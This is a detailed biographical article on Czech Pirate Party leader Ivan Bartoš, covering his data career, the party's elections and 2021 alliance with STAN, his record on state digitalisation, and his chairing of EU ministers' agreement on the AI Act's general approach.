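# Ivan Bartoš: From Czech Pirate Party Leader to Deputy Prime Minister for Digitalisation

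## Education, database work and a party outside parliament, to 2017

Ivan Bartoš (born 20 March 1980) is a Czech database specialist and politician who led the Czech Pirate Party for most of the years from 2009 to 2024. The party is liberal and has its roots in copyright reform, privacy and open government. He first entered the lower house of the Czech parliament in October 2017. From December 2021 to September 2024 he was Deputy Prime Minister for Digitalisation and Minister of Regional Development in Petr Fiala's government. In that role he chaired the meeting at which EU governments agreed their common position on the EU's artificial intelligence law, the AI Act. Fiala dismissed him after a new state system for building permits failed. Since the October 2025 election he has been in opposition, as vice-chair of the Pirate group and a member of the Defence Committee, according to the Czech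 Chamber of Deputies' *Ivan Bartoš*.

### How Czech parties win seats

The lower house of the Czech parliament, the Chamber of Deputies, has 200 seats, and a government needs its confidence to stay in office. The upper house, the Senate, has 81 members, each from a separate constituency. Deputies win their seats by proportional representation. Parties put up a list of candidates in each of 14 regions, and a voter picks one list. A party with less than 5% of the national vote gets no seats, however well it did in a single region. Willoughby reported for Czech public radio, in *Bartoš retains post as Czech Pirate Party leader*, that the Pirates first passed that threshold in October 2017. For eight years before that, their votes for the Chamber produced no deputies.

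A voter can also give preferential votes to up to four candidates on the chosen list. A candidate who receives them from at least 5% of the party's voters in the region moves to the top of the list, ahead of candidates the party had ranked higher. The rule matters most when two parties share a list, because supporters of one can move its candidates above those of the other.

### Information science at Charles University

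Bartoš grew up in Jablonec nad Nisou, an industrial town in northern Bohemia. In *Hurikán Ivan* (Ohnisko, 2021), a book-length interview, he says he went to the United States at seventeen and returned a year later with an American school-leaving certificate. He then took the Czech school-leaving examination as well. In 1999 he enrolled at two faculties of Charles University in Prague. At the Hussite Theological Faculty he studied psychosocial sciences, which he describes in the interview as good training for the care of infirm and elderly people. At the Faculty of Arts he studied information science and librarianship, which became his main subject. His official CV, *Ivan Bartoš* (Government of the Czech Republic), also lists a winter semester in 2004 at the computer science department of the University of New Orleans, and the title of PhDr. in 2005. That title ranks below the Czech research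 doctorate, the Ph.D., which he earned later.

Bartoš studied information science at Charles University, a subject closer to librarianship than to mathematics or informatics. People often assume he studied those two subjects instead, according to *The most important thing in politics is to keep learning*, a 2018 interview in the magazine Czech Leaders. Information science deals with how people and institutions record, organise and find information, and programming is only one of its tools. His CV places him in a computer science department only for the semester in New Orleans.

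Bartoš's doctoral thesis, *Metodologie a problémy při transformaci dat a určení jejího významu* (Bartoš, 2012), starts from the fact that two databases can each run without a fault and still cause problems when someone tries to join them. Part of the difficulty is technical, since the sources are of different types, but often it comes from how each system's makers understood what they were recording. In an invented example, a town's property register stores an address as one line of text and counts a house with two entrances as two buildings, while the tax office splits the address into street, number and postcode and counts one building. Neither office has made a mistake, but whoever moves the records from one system to the other must decide which entries refer to the same house, and a bad rule will lose some houses and duplicate others.

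Bartoš's thesis sets out a methodology for judging data and moving them between incompatible systems. The first of its four parts describes how to grade the quality of the data in the source system before anyone extracts information from it. Documentation for such systems is notoriously poor, so he chose methods that need hardly any help from the people who built or run them. The first step is data profiling, which means gathering simple statistics about the stored data. An analyst checks, for example, how many entries in a column are empty, how many differ from one another and what form they take, and infers from the contents what proper documentation would have explained. The thesis's keywords also include data cleaning and conversion, the "weight" of information, semantic mapping (matching items by meaning when their labels differ) and ontologies (formal descriptions of the kinds of things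 in a field and the relations between them).

The university catalogue lists the thesis in English as *Methodology and problems of data transformation and determine its importance*, supervised by Richard Papík and defended on 26 September 2012. That is the date to use, although the Government of the Czech Republic gives 2005 to 2015 for the doctoral studies, and EveryPolitician, a database of office-holders that draws mostly on Wikidata, gives 2013 for the degree. A late graduation ceremony might explain 2013, but there is no obvious explanation for 2015.

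### Six jobs with data

By the time of the defence, Bartoš had worked with databases for nine years. His government CV gives little more than job titles and dates. From 2003 to 2005 he was database administrator and designer at Newton Media, a media-monitoring company. An administrator keeps a database running, and a designer decides what it stores and how it is structured. From 2005 to 2010 he was a senior engineer at the online recruitment company Monster, working on Oracle databases, a commercial product common in large firms. The CV also lists him as a senior analyst at the mobile operator MobilKom in 2009 and 2010, for its management information system, which turns company records into reports for managers. From 2010 to 2014 he was "functionality architect" at T-Mobile, a role that normally involves working out what a system must do and how its parts will share the work before programmers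 build it.

He was marketing director of AirJobs.cz, a job portal, in 2015 and 2016. His last job before parliament, in 2016 and 2017, was as a consultant on data warehouses and business intelligence at Physter Technology. A data warehouse combines data from several of a company's systems for analysis, so this work was close to the subject of his thesis. Forum 2000's *Ivan Bartoš*, a short conference profile, also lists a company called EMTC among his employers, without a post or a date.

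Five of his six posts were specialist jobs and the one directorship was in marketing, so this record does not support calling him a former "tech executive". His role in AirJobs is also less clear than it appears in the CV. The Government of the Czech Republic credits him with launching the portal, while the e-Governance Conference's *Ivan Bartoš* (2022) describes him only as present at the launch. The weaker description fits the post of marketing director better, though a founder may well hold that post in a small company.

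### The Pirates before parliament

Bartoš was still working at Monster when the Czech Pirates appeared. They modelled themselves on the Swedish Pirate Party, which Rick Falkvinge had founded in 2006 to campaign for freedom on the internet. The Czech organisers opened a website in April 2009, and within two days 1,800 people had signed an online petition to register a party. These signatures did not count, because Czech law requires 1,000 on paper. The organisers applied to the Ministry of the Interior on 27 May, and the ministry registered the party on 17 June. On 28 June, a founding forum at Průhonice, near Prague, elected Kamil Horký as chairman and announced the main elements of a programme. In late October, the party's general assembly met for the first time, in Albrechtice nad Orlicí, and replaced him with Bartoš, then 29.

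Accounts of Bartoš's part in founding the Czech Pirate Party differ slightly. His government CV lists him as one of the founders, but he told Czech Leaders in 2018, "I was not the founder." Both can be true, since a party may have many founders and one initiator. The party's later profile of him as a candidate describes him as present at its birth but does not use the word "founder". According to Forum 2000, he joined in 2009, when the party began. He was therefore a member from the start, but another man was its first chairman.

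The Czech Pirate Party's early demands were copyright reform, privacy and freedom online, civil liberties, and a state that publishes what it does. Its slide presentation *kopirovaci monopol* ("copying monopoly"), which does not carry Bartoš's name, sets out the reasoning on copyright. It places copyright in a line of temporary monopolies going back to about 1500 and distinguishes three economic justifications for it: protecting printers' investment and making censorship possible in 1550, strengthening authors against publishers by 1710, and benefiting the public by increasing the number of books in the United States by 1789. The last is the most useful to reformers, because it implies that lawmakers who restrict copying owe the public some evidence that the restriction leads to more works. The slides are less fair to defenders of copyright. They reduce the economic motive for restricting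 copies to a wish to earn more money, which leaves out authors who could not afford to write unpaid.

The presentation's timeline also includes the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), an international treaty on the enforcement of copyright and trademarks. In the first half of 2012 it set off protests across the Czech Republic, in which the Pirates took part with Bartoš as chairman. Opponents feared that the treaty would push internet providers into policing what their customers shared, so the dispute was about surveillance as well as copyright. The European Parliament rejected the treaty that July.

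In an earlier campaign over state secrecy, the party launched PirateLeaks, a whistle-blowing site modelled on WikiLeaks, in December 2010. The site was meant to supply journalists with evidence of government corruption, and with documents that ought to be public under the Czech freedom of information act but that the authorities would release only on formal request. Bartoš later expressed the principle behind it when he complained to Czech Leaders that ministers treat their ministries' data as something to hand out when asked, yet "the data does not belong to them". He added that the party shared any relevant data it obtained at once, and that everything it produced was copyleft, meaning that others may copy and change it as long as they pass on the same freedom.

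In the same interview he warned that technology could become the tool of a "digital totalitarian régime". After the 2017 election, Bartoš told the Polish journalist Sławek Blich, in *Finally a healthy dose of anti-establishment*, that everyone's health and tax records were already in some system, so the state should at least turn its systems into a free and accessible service for citizens.

### Three elections and two breaks

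Bartoš led the party into its first parliamentary election in May 2010, and it won 0.8% of the vote. He kept the chairmanship in August 2012, beating Petr Bajgar by 57 votes to 14, according to Wikipedia's *2012 Czech Pirate Party leadership election*. A newspaper headline from the time gave the party's membership as two hundred. In October 2012, Libor Michálek, a whistle-blower whom the Pirates had nominated jointly with two other parties, won a seat in the Senate, the upper house of parliament.

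His first term ended on 25 June 2013. The post was vacant until he returned to it on 7 October, less than three weeks before an early parliamentary election. The Pirates won 2.66% of the vote, more than three times their 2010 share but only about half the 5% needed to enter parliament.

The Pirates came much closer to winning seats in the European Parliament election of May 2014. Bartoš headed the list, and the party took 4.78% of the vote (Deník N, *EU ohrozuji lobbisti i oligarchove Babis je jako prodejce hrncu*, 2019), missing the 5% threshold, which also applied in this election, by 0.22 percentage points. Its share had risen, but it received fewer votes because turnout was only about 18%, compared with 59% the previous autumn.

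He resigned on 6 June 2014, together with the deputy leaders Lenka Wagnerová and Michal Havránek. Velinger reported in *Bartoš steps down as Pirate leader* that he accepted political responsibility for the party's failure to win a seat, in a Facebook post, and stayed on as an ordinary member. Velinger describes his earlier break, in 2013, as half a year long, but by the dates of his terms it lasted about three and a half months. Lukáš Černohorský succeeded him. That autumn the Pirates entered many local councils and won the mayor's office in the spa town of Mariánské Lázně.

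Černohorský did not run again in 2016. Members voted online on 2 April, and Bartoš beat Bajgar for the second time, by 126 votes to 32 according to Wikipedia's *2016 Czech Pirate Party leadership election*. He won four votes in five, the same share as in 2012. The party had more than doubled its membership since then but was still small. According to Fraňková's *Ivan Bartoš elected chairman of Pirate Party*, it had over 430 members, four seats on the Prague city assembly and 29 representatives in municipalities across the country.

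Bartoš explained the party's lean years to Blich. The Swedish programme of internet freedom and civil liberties appealed to "maybe 15%" of the population, he said. People who struggle to pay for a broken washing machine have more pressing worries, he argued, and progressive politics has to begin with their basic security. He also blamed the party's members for mostly talking to people who already agreed with them. Whenever the leadership tried to put something more simply, he said, core supporters complained that it had used the wrong expression or left too much out.

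To address this, the party kept the fundamentals of its programme and changed the presentation. Volunteers surveyed about 1,500 people on the pros and cons of voting for the Pirates, and the party then cut its long, hyperlinked explanations down to a few main reasons. He estimated that at least half the population could now understand the message. He gave both this figure and the 15% just after winning, and cited no measurement for either in the interview. The diagnosis fits the results of 2010 and 2013, when the party never came near the threshold. It fits 2014 less well, because the Pirates almost won a European seat before the simplification, though with a much smaller electorate than the one that gave them 22 deputies, including Bartoš, in October 2017.

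## Member of parliament and head of an electoral alliance, 2017 to 2021

In the October 2017 election the Pirates won 546,393 votes, four times as many as in 2013. They came third with 10.79% and took 22 of the 200 seats. ANO, the movement led by the businessman Andrej Babiš, came first with 29.64% and 78 seats, and the conservative Civic Democrats came second with 11.32%. Bartoš had predicted about 10% for the Pirates in March, when one poll had them at 5.5%.

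### Protest votes from prosperous places

Bartoš put the result down to simpler messages, but few of those messages were about the internet. The campaign strategist Jakub Horák worked from an analysis in which protest issues mattered more than digitisation, according to Šárovec's *Assured Newcomers on a Squally Sea* (2019). Voters wanted to be able to recall politicians, see public contracts and make officials pay for the damage they cause. The party toured the country in a former prison bus with the slogan "Let us go after them!", and volunteers handed out almost a million copies of its campaign newspaper. Television debates also helped by letting candidates show that they had views on other subjects, according to NDI's *Czech Pirate Party*, a profile by an American institute that supports democratic parties.

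Voters who explained their choice mentioned Bartoš, the party's youth, a wish for change, digitisation and transparency. In an expert survey that Šárovec cites, the Pirates scored 9 out of 10 for the weight they gave to fighting corruption, the highest of the nine Czech parties rated. Maškarinec (2020) found that the party did much better in developed areas than in structurally disadvantaged ones, often in places where the traditional right had been strong. Bartoš thought progressive politics should begin with the people with the broken washing machine, but they were probably not the ones who elected him.

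### The committee and the right to digital services

From November 2017 to November 2021, Bartoš chaired the Chamber's Committee on Public Administration and Regional Development. Czech committees examine bills in detail after the first reading and recommend changes to the full Chamber. A chairman runs the meetings and has one vote, like any other member. The post gave Bartoš, then an opposition deputy, four years' experience in the field of the ministry he later headed.

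His name is also on Act No. 12/2020, on the right to digital services. It entitles people and companies to deal with the state online and requires offices to accept that choice. The anti-corruption campaign Rekonstrukce státu pointed out that those who prefer paper may keep using it. The right covers every public service the state can in principle provide remotely, which excludes weddings and the collection of an identity card.

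Offices have to supply suitable forms, reuse data that a person has already given to the state, and confirm what the person has done online. Under section 13, which the Digitální a informační agentura (the state's digital agency) quotes in its guidance, a service must not depend on one platform or technology, unless independence would cost too much, weaken security or harm another protected public interest. Its output must be in an open format. That section is close to the Pirates' preference for free software and open data. According to Samkova's *Digitalizace v oblasti statni spravy v CR*, however, municipalities and regions can choose whether to offer digital services in their own affairs.

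The act gave the state one year to compile a catalogue of all its services and four more years to digitise them. Bartoš would be minister for most of those four years.

He was one of the bill's sponsors, but there is little evidence that he wrote it. The first draft came from the private sector, mainly the industry association ICT Unie, according to *Digitalizace Česka prošla Poslaneckou sněmovnou*, an epravo.cz article by three lawyers who had worked on the law. The lawyers also credit an unnamed parliamentary committee with early work. Deloitte's *Zákon roku 2019*, the shortlist for an annual vote on the best new law, lists Bartoš third among the deputies who proposed the bill, after Barbora Kořanová and Martin Kupka. Deputies from all parties backed the bill, and it passed the Chamber with the votes of 163 of the 166 members present.

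The legal scholar Pavel Mates leaned towards seeing such agreement as a sign that the law demanded little of anyone, rather than that it was good. He suspected that no party wanted to appear to oppose digitisation, and asked how much of the act's 14 sections was already in existing law. A Polish review of his article, *Pavel Mates, Právo na digitální služby*, reports his conclusion that the act did not achieve its ambitious aims. Voters in the Deloitte poll nevertheless gave it first place with 47%.

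The right was also of limited use to people who could not prove their identity online. The state's electronic identity card required a card reader, an application and several codes, and hardly anyone used it, according to epravo.cz. A few weeks later the Chamber therefore allowed banks to confirm their customers' identities, so that from 2021 people could also access state services with their internet-banking login. In the same period it voted for partly digital building permits.

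### From opposition to an alliance

The party grew quickly in these years. After the 2018 local elections, the Pirate Zdeněk Hřib became mayor of Prague, and the party's seats on the city assembly rose from four to 13. In the European election of May 2019 it won three seats with 13.95% of the vote, almost three times its 2014 share, though the chairman had talked of up to 20%. By September 2019 it had 972 members, still very few for a party of its size. After the 2020 regional elections it joined the governments of nine of the 13 regions, with partners from across the political spectrum.

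In the Chamber, the Pirates opposed Babiš, who governed for most of the term with Communist support. In *The Pirates of Czechia*, Maškarinec and Naxera (2022) write that the party relied on thorough, data-rich analyses in opposition, for instance when criticising the government's pandemic measures. Bartoš's main move against Babiš was to seek an electoral alliance with STAN, the Mayors and Independents. In October and November 2020, he and Jakub Michálek, who led the party's deputies, tried to persuade members that the Pirates could beat ANO and remove Babiš only through this alliance, CNN Prima NEWS reported at the time.

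The Pirates and STAN had good reasons to ally. STAN was strong in small municipalities and the Pirates in cities, and the electoral system put small parties at a disadvantage. In 2017 ANO had won 39% of the seats with nearly 30% of the vote, while STAN had won only 3% with 5.2%. In January 2021, 92% of STAN's members approved the agreement, which made Bartoš the alliance's national leader, according to CNN Prima NEWS. The Pirates were to head ten of the 14 regional lists, pay two thirds of the campaign costs and receive twice as many ministers as STAN. On 3 February, just after the parties had agreed to run together, the Constitutional Court made running separately less of a disadvantage by striking down the part of the electoral law that favoured large parties.

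A poll for Česká televize (2021), the public broadcaster, put the alliance first in April with 27%, ahead of ANO on 21%. In the October election it received 15.62%, or 839,776 votes, and came third behind ANO and SPOLU, an alliance of three centre-right parties led by the Civic Democrat Petr Fiala. Havlík and Lysek (2022), in *The Czech 2021 General Election and Its Impact on the Party System*, point out that this was roughly what the Pirates and STAN had won in total when they ran separately in 2017. The alliance had lost its spring lead before voters cast any preferential votes. ANO and other opponents had spent months calling the Pirates "neo-Marxists" who welcomed refugees, but it is impossible to tell from the election results alone how many votes the alliance lost as a result.

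### How 37 seats became four

The alliance won 37 seats, 33 for STAN and four for the Pirates. Preferential votes produced that split, because candidates who pass the 5% mark move up the list in order of how many of these votes they received.

The list won two seats in the Pardubice region. The Pirate Mikuláš Ferjenčík stood first on it, and STAN's Jiří Hájek and Tomáš Dubský stood second and fifth. Without preferential votes, Ferjenčík and Hájek would have been elected. But according to the Czech Statistical Office, Dubský received 6,825 preferential votes and Hájek 6,554, each from about 17% of the list's voters. Five Pirates in the region also passed the 5% mark, but with fewer votes than either of them, so STAN won both seats and Ferjenčík lost his place in parliament.

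The Pirates lost the most seats to STAN in the regions where the alliance won the most. In Prague, the alliance won six seats and Pirates held five of the first six places on the list. Their candidates received 48% of the preferential votes but took only two seats, because STAN's supporters concentrated 65% of their votes on its first four candidates, while the Pirates' votes beyond their list leader were spread thinly. In Central Bohemia, Pirates held four of the first six places but won only one of the alliance's six seats. In these two regions alone, the Pirates lost six seats to STAN. Their only other seat was in the Ústí nad Labem region, where Bartoš stood.

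Nationally, STAN's candidates received two thirds of the 1.2 million preferential votes, although the Pirates supplied more than half of the candidates. The Czech Statistical Office's *Souhrnný přehled o výsledcích přednostního hlasování* (a summary of preferential voting) shows 85 STAN candidates and 44 Pirates above the 5% mark.

In a survey by the polling agency STEM, 61% of the alliance's voters nevertheless said they had chosen it mainly because of the Pirates. But only 29% of the Pirates' supporters had used preferential votes, against 58% of STAN's. Out of every 100 alliance voters, that makes about 18 Pirate supporters and 23 STAN supporters who used them, a ratio well short of two to one. The rest of the gap must come from STAN's supporters marking more names each, or from Pirate sympathisers marking STAN candidates. In another poll, reported by CNN Prima NEWS, about a quarter of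 the alliance's voters said they had marked candidates out of dislike for the Pirates.

Maškarinec and Naxera count 27 STAN candidates who won seats after overtaking Pirates placed above them on the lists, but the Pirates' net loss was smaller because some of these candidates, like Hájek, would have won seats anyway. CNN Prima NEWS, reporting the STEM survey, put the Pirates on at least 22 seats if nobody had used preferential votes, which would mean a loss of 18 or more. That estimate is only a rough guide because it appears to be 61% of 37 seats, a proportional share rather than a count of list places.

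The Pirates blamed their partner, STAN. Their internal analysis, obtained by CNN Prima NEWS (2021), accused STAN of breaking a promise not to campaign for its own candidates at the Pirates' expense. It said STAN had done so for 26 of its 33 new deputies. It also said that on election day STAN's chairman, Vít Rakušan, had paid to promote a post asking for preferential votes for his assistant, who was twelfth on her list and won a seat. Rakušan denied any breach, saying that Pirate candidates had campaigned in the same way and that STAN simply had better-known names in the regions.

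Maškarinec and Naxera agree with the Pirates that STAN often violated the agreement, but they still hold the Pirates chiefly responsible. Figures from the previous election support this judgment. In 2017, 45.8% of STAN's voters had used preferential votes, compared with 12.9% of the Pirates' voters, according to the post-election survey that Havlík and Lysek cite. The Pirates, who prided themselves on their use of data, could have seen the danger when they drew up the joint lists. Maškarinec and Naxera also suggest that the leadership may have knowingly sacrificed some seats to get rid of Babiš. That is hard to reconcile with Havlík and Lysek's account, in which the party's leaders were surprised on election night.

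### Joining the government with four deputies

Babiš lost office. SPOLU and the alliance had 108 seats between them and agreed to govern together, with Fiala as prime minister. The Pirates then had to decide whether to join a government that would have had 104 seats, still a majority, without them.

Opponents of joining based their case on that number. A commentary for CNN Prima NEWS argued that if the Pirates objected to something, their partners could tell them to leave. The party's vice-chair Radek Holomčík warned that no party had a veto under the coalition agreement, so the Pirates would share responsibility for decisions they opposed. Roman Kučera, a member from Prague, recalled that the Greens and the Social Democrats had dropped out of parliament after serving as junior partners, according to bne IntelliNews' *Czech Pirate party finally approves coalition agreement, opening door for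 new government* (2021).

Bartoš argued that joining the government was a commitment to the people who had voted for the alliance, and that the Pirates could act as a watchdog from inside. They were offered three ministerial posts: regional development together with digitalisation, foreign affairs, and legislation. Before the election they had negotiated a two-to-one advantage over STAN, which was now to have four ministers, but three posts were still a lot for a party with four deputies. If the Pirates had stayed out, they would have given up those posts and still been unable to bring the government down.

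The members agreed with him and approved the coalition agreement in an online vote that ended on 15 November 2021. Of the 1,082 who took part, 888 (82%) voted in favour, according to the European Pirate Party's *Pirátská strana v Čské republice vstupuje do vlády* (2021). Approval required 60%. The result made the Czech Pirates the first Pirate party to join a regular government.

Bartoš kept his seat in parliament after his own appointment, although the Pirates had long opposed holding several offices at once. CNN Prima NEWS reported that dozens of members objected on the party forum to deputies also serving as ministers. It also reported that the next candidate in line for his seat belonged to STAN and had said she would keep it. If Bartoš had resigned, the Pirates would have been down to three deputies.

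Bartoš also had to defend the chairmanship against the senator Lukáš Wagenknecht, who argued that the party was becoming a submissive appendage of its partners and might fail again in the 2022 local elections. Bartoš admitted he was partly to blame for the result in October but said the party would come out of it stronger. On 8 January 2022, already a minister, he beat Wagenknecht in the second round by 662 votes to 265. His share was just under 70%, compared with about 80% when he returned to the chairmanship in 2016.

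## Deputy Prime Minister: digital services and the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

Bartoš took up two posts with very different powers on 17 December 2021. As Minister of Regional Development he ran a full ministry, which covered planning and building law, housing, tourism, public procurement rules and the coordination of EU funds. As Deputy Prime Minister for Digitalisation he had a team at the Office of the Government but no ministry. He could set priorities, bring proposals to the cabinet and chair the Government Council for the Information Society, an advisory body on state IT, but he could not tell another minister which system to build or how to spend that ministry's budget. Only the cabinet as a whole could give ministries binding tasks.

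The council Bartoš chaired had lacked both the powers and the capacity to coordinate ministries under the previous government, according to Rekonstrukce státu's *Plnění slibů digitalizace*, and the national digital plan was a collection of separate IT projects with no priorities among them. As a more senior chairman, Bartoš could press ministries harder, but he still had to persuade them. In May 2022 he sent other offices a report on how ready the state's IT projects were and gave them a week to comment. The telecommunications regulator asked him to add its claim for extra money to the report, according to Vláda ČR's *Vypořádání připomínek k materiálu s názvem Zpráva o stavu připravenosti ICT projektů* (2022).

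### An unfinished catalogue

The act on the right to digital services, which Bartoš had co-sponsored as a deputy, was due to take full effect on 1 February 2025. From that day, people would be able to sue the state if they could not use a service online. By 2024 the catalogue required by the act listed 7,954 services in 394 areas of administration, divided into more than 25,000 separate actions such as filing an application.

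Bartoš's office reviewed the work in March 2022 and found it well behind schedule. The previous government should have registered every area of administration by the end of 2020, but nine months later it had dealt with only 84.5% of them. When the office did its review, 14 areas were still missing and only a third of the services had a description. Nobody was coordinating the interactive forms, and ministries planned to open most of their online channels in 2024 and 2025, just before the deadline for opening them.

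These findings come from Digitální Česko's *Plnění Zákona o právu na digitální služby k 03/2024* (2024), a presentation that Bartoš submitted, and he had an interest in making what he inherited look poor. But the Supreme Audit Office (NKÚ) supports him on the timetable. Its *II. souhrnná zpráva o digitalizaci veřejné správy ČR*, which draws on 51 audits over five years, reports that central offices kept postponing their self-service channels to the end of 2024.

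By March 2024, after two years, the catalogue was nearly complete, but few services were fully online. Offices had registered 98% of services, and 77% had a description that was finished or awaiting approval. Only 6% had a published form, and only 13% were available through a self-service portal, which can fill in data the state already holds.

Bartoš's office then gave every other office until 10 May to name a responsible person, until 17 May to check existing forms and until the end of the year to finish all forms and portals. If an office had not published a form by then, people could submit their request in almost any file format, and its officials would have to process it.

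### The agency and the identity app

The main institutional change of his term was the creation of the Digital and Information Agency (DIA), which began work in 2023. It runs shared digital services, reviews government IT projects and helps other offices comply with the law. In February and March 2024, for instance, it processed and published 174 service descriptions. Digitální Česko stated that the agency could not, would not and should not do the offices' work for them.

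The most visible product for the public was eDoklady, an app that shows an identity card on a phone. Soon after taking office, Bartoš said Czechs might be able to use an electronic identity card alongside the plastic one in 2023, including at roadside checks (CNN Prima News, *Občanka už nebude v peněžence potřeba*). The app launched in January 2024. At first only central government offices had to accept it, and other authorities followed in stages.

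NKÚ also credits the state with progress between 2020 and 2024. Drivers can apply for a licence online, and since July 2024 a register of representation has let people record that someone else may act for them. The auditors put bank identity first among the successes, but that service began before Bartoš took office. DIA could launch the register, but its usefulness depends on ministries preparing templates for powers of attorney.

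The auditors found that at the beginning of February 2025, four months after Bartoš had left office, people could reach only 1,621 of 8,916 services (18%) through self-service channels, although the state had spent more than 50 billion crowns on digital projects from 2020 to 2024. The catalogue also overstated progress, because it counted a service as digital even if only one of its several dozen steps was. Officials often processed citizens' online forms by hand.

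This is consistent with Bartoš's figures, since his own presentation had put self-service at 13% ten months earlier. The two accounts differ more over responsibility. Bartoš's office blamed the previous government for the lack of central coordination, but the auditors found that the problem had outlasted his term. DIA had too little power to impose common solutions and no real influence over IT budgets, so ministries went on building parallel systems. An Interior Ministry project that ran from 2017 to 2023 proposed 56 measures to make dealing with offices easier, but only four came into use because the offices concerned were not interested in the rest. Bartoš could hardly have overcome that resistance alone, but the government in which he was responsible for digitalisation created DIA without the means to do so.

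He did have one indirect form of influence over other ministries, because the Ministry of Regional Development managed EU money that paid for many of their systems. It approved all 22 of the Interior Ministry's requests to change a project for drafting and publishing laws electronically, even as the project grew from three years to nine and its budget almost doubled to 903 million crowns. The requests continued until December 2024, and it is unclear how many came during his term.

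Deputies later moved the legal deadline to February 2027. In June 2026 the state counted 2,220 services as digitised since 2020, according to Rada vlády pro informační společnost's *Jednání Rady vlády pro informační společnost* (2026). That is 36% of the 6,182 services it considered suitable for digitisation and 25% of all 8,916. The suitable total excludes 2,420 services that the state judged uneconomic to digitise.

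### Chairing the telecoms ministers

Bartoš chaired the EU Council's meetings of telecommunications and digital ministers from July to December 2022, when it was the Czech Republic's turn to chair most Council meetings. The role passes to a different country every six months. In the Council, national ministers amend and adopt EU laws together with the elected European Parliament. Most of the drafting happens below ministerial level, where working parties of national officials go through a text article by article and ambassadors settle most of what remains. Ministers then give the formal agreement.

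Shortly before the Czech presidency of the EU Council began, a POLITICO profile called Bartoš an odd choice for the "honest broker" a presidency is supposed to be between governments, because he had made his name by calling other politicians superficial and incompetent. His party colleague Markéta Gregorová disagreed and described him as accommodating and persuasive. She was more worried about the Pirates' "very weak position" in the Czech coalition. Jan Míča, his main EU adviser, warned that the war in Ukraine would take up most of the country's attention.

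In an interview summarised in IAPP's *Upcoming Czech presidency prioritizing digital approach*, Bartoš said he wanted general approaches on both the AI Act and the Data Act, a law on access to industrial data. General approaches are the common positions with which governments enter talks with Parliament. He achieved one on the AI Act. On the Data Act, his officials drafted two compromise texts and were preparing a third when the ministers met in December, but the work passed to Sweden.

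The ministers also agreed a position on a European digital identity wallet, a phone app for proving one's identity across the EU. Under the plan, public bodies, large online platforms and private services that need strong identity checks would have to accept it. The wallet had to meet the EU's highest assurance level, which means a very high degree of confidence that the holder is the person named, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications)* (2022). Users would share only the data a service needed. Bartoš called the wallet "indispensable" and stressed that people would keep control over their data. The EU adopted the law creating the wallet in 2024.

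### How the AI position took shape

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Slovenia and France chaired talks on it before the Czech Republic did. Slovenia's text of November 2021 extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and excluded national security from the law. Both changes were later among the main points of the Czech text.

The first Czech discussion paper largely followed the French approach. Bertuzzi reported for the news outlet Euractiv that Czechia used it to ask governments for direction on four unresolved matters: the definition of AI, high-risk systems, enforcement and national security. National officials discussed it on 5 July. Mangin reported in *AI, digital ID wallet and cybersecurity of institutions* that Bartoš told a European Parliament committee on 13 July that he wanted a common position by the end of the year. By late September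 the working party was on the third Czech version.

The presidency sent out its final text in November, after another round of written comments, and the ambassadors endorsed it on the 18th. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* treated the matter as settled that day. Bartoš therefore opened the ministers' meeting on 6 December with an agreed text. The ministers supported it unanimously, though Germany added a statement asking for improvements during the talks with Parliament.

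Bartoš set the goal, represented the presidency in public and presided over the final agreement. Czech officials and diplomats drafted the compromises, and other governments supplied many of the demands. There is no evidence that he personally wrote any of the provisions.

### What the governments agreed on AI

The Commission's draft defined AI partly through a list of techniques that included statistical methods, and many governments feared it would cover ordinary software. The Czech paper offered several options, the narrowest of which covered only machine learning. The governments chose a middle course in the general approach, which covered machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data, and logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which it reasons from facts and rules that people have encoded.

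The strictest duties applied to high-risk systems. The Commission's draft classed some systems as high-risk solely because they were used for listed purposes, such as recruitment, credit and policing. The general approach added a second test, which excluded listed systems that were unlikely to seriously violate fundamental rights or cause other significant risks.

Under an earlier Czech version, a system would be high-risk only if its output took effect without human review or was more than an accessory to a human decision, according to Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk*. A program that rejects job applicants would meet that condition, but one that only puts their files in a standard format would not. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a program that only advises a recruiter but in practice makes the decision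 because the recruiter accepts nearly every recommendation.

The governments also added critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance to the list, and removed crime analytics, the checking of travel documents and police detection of deepfakes, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra.

The Commission's draft had no separate provisions for general-purpose AI, meaning systems with many possible uses. The general approach extended some high-risk duties to such systems if they could be put to high-risk uses, but left the details to a later Commission act, which would follow a consultation and an impact assessment. The ministers met six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the public was just discovering this kind of AI.

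The ban on social scoring, which means judging people by their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse as a result, now covered companies as well as public authorities. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerable groups now also protected people vulnerable because of their social or economic situation.

The text excluded military, defence and national-security uses from the law. It still covered police, but they could use live facial recognition and similar systems in public places when strictly necessary for specified purposes, and special rules protected the confidentiality of their operational data, according to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022).

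### Objections from business and rights groups

Business groups welcomed the narrower definition but thought the high-risk class was still too wide. BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of employers' associations, complained that the class overlapped with existing product-safety law and that companies would have to wait for a further act to learn how the new test worked. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, found the classification too vague and wanted each application assessed individually.

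BusinessEurope objected most strongly to the rules on general-purpose AI. It argued that they were inconsistent with a law based on the risk of particular uses, and that their effect on open-source software was unknown. It asked for a full impact assessment, which the general approach already required before the duties could apply. The larger disagreement, over whether the law should cover such systems at all, remained.

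Civil-rights groups called for stronger protection in an open letter to Bartoš and his fellow ministers, published as AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections*. They listed "serious shortcomings" in the text and said essential safeguards were missing. On the day of the vote, AlgorithmWatch criticised the wide exemptions for security authorities.

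The national-security exemption remained in dispute throughout the later talks with Parliament. Governments could point to the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. Critics replied that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, and Amnesty International's *EU AI Act* argued that a blanket exemption went against the EU Court of Justice's established case law. The critics' argument was stronger, at least where a government buys an ordinary commercial system that is exempt only because of its stated purpose.

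Bartoš publicly answered both camps by saying that the text struck a "delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights. For the rights groups, it let people complain to a supervisory authority, required users of emotion-recognition systems to inform those exposed to them, and made more public bodies register their high-risk systems. These measures did not help people affected by systems outside the law's scope.

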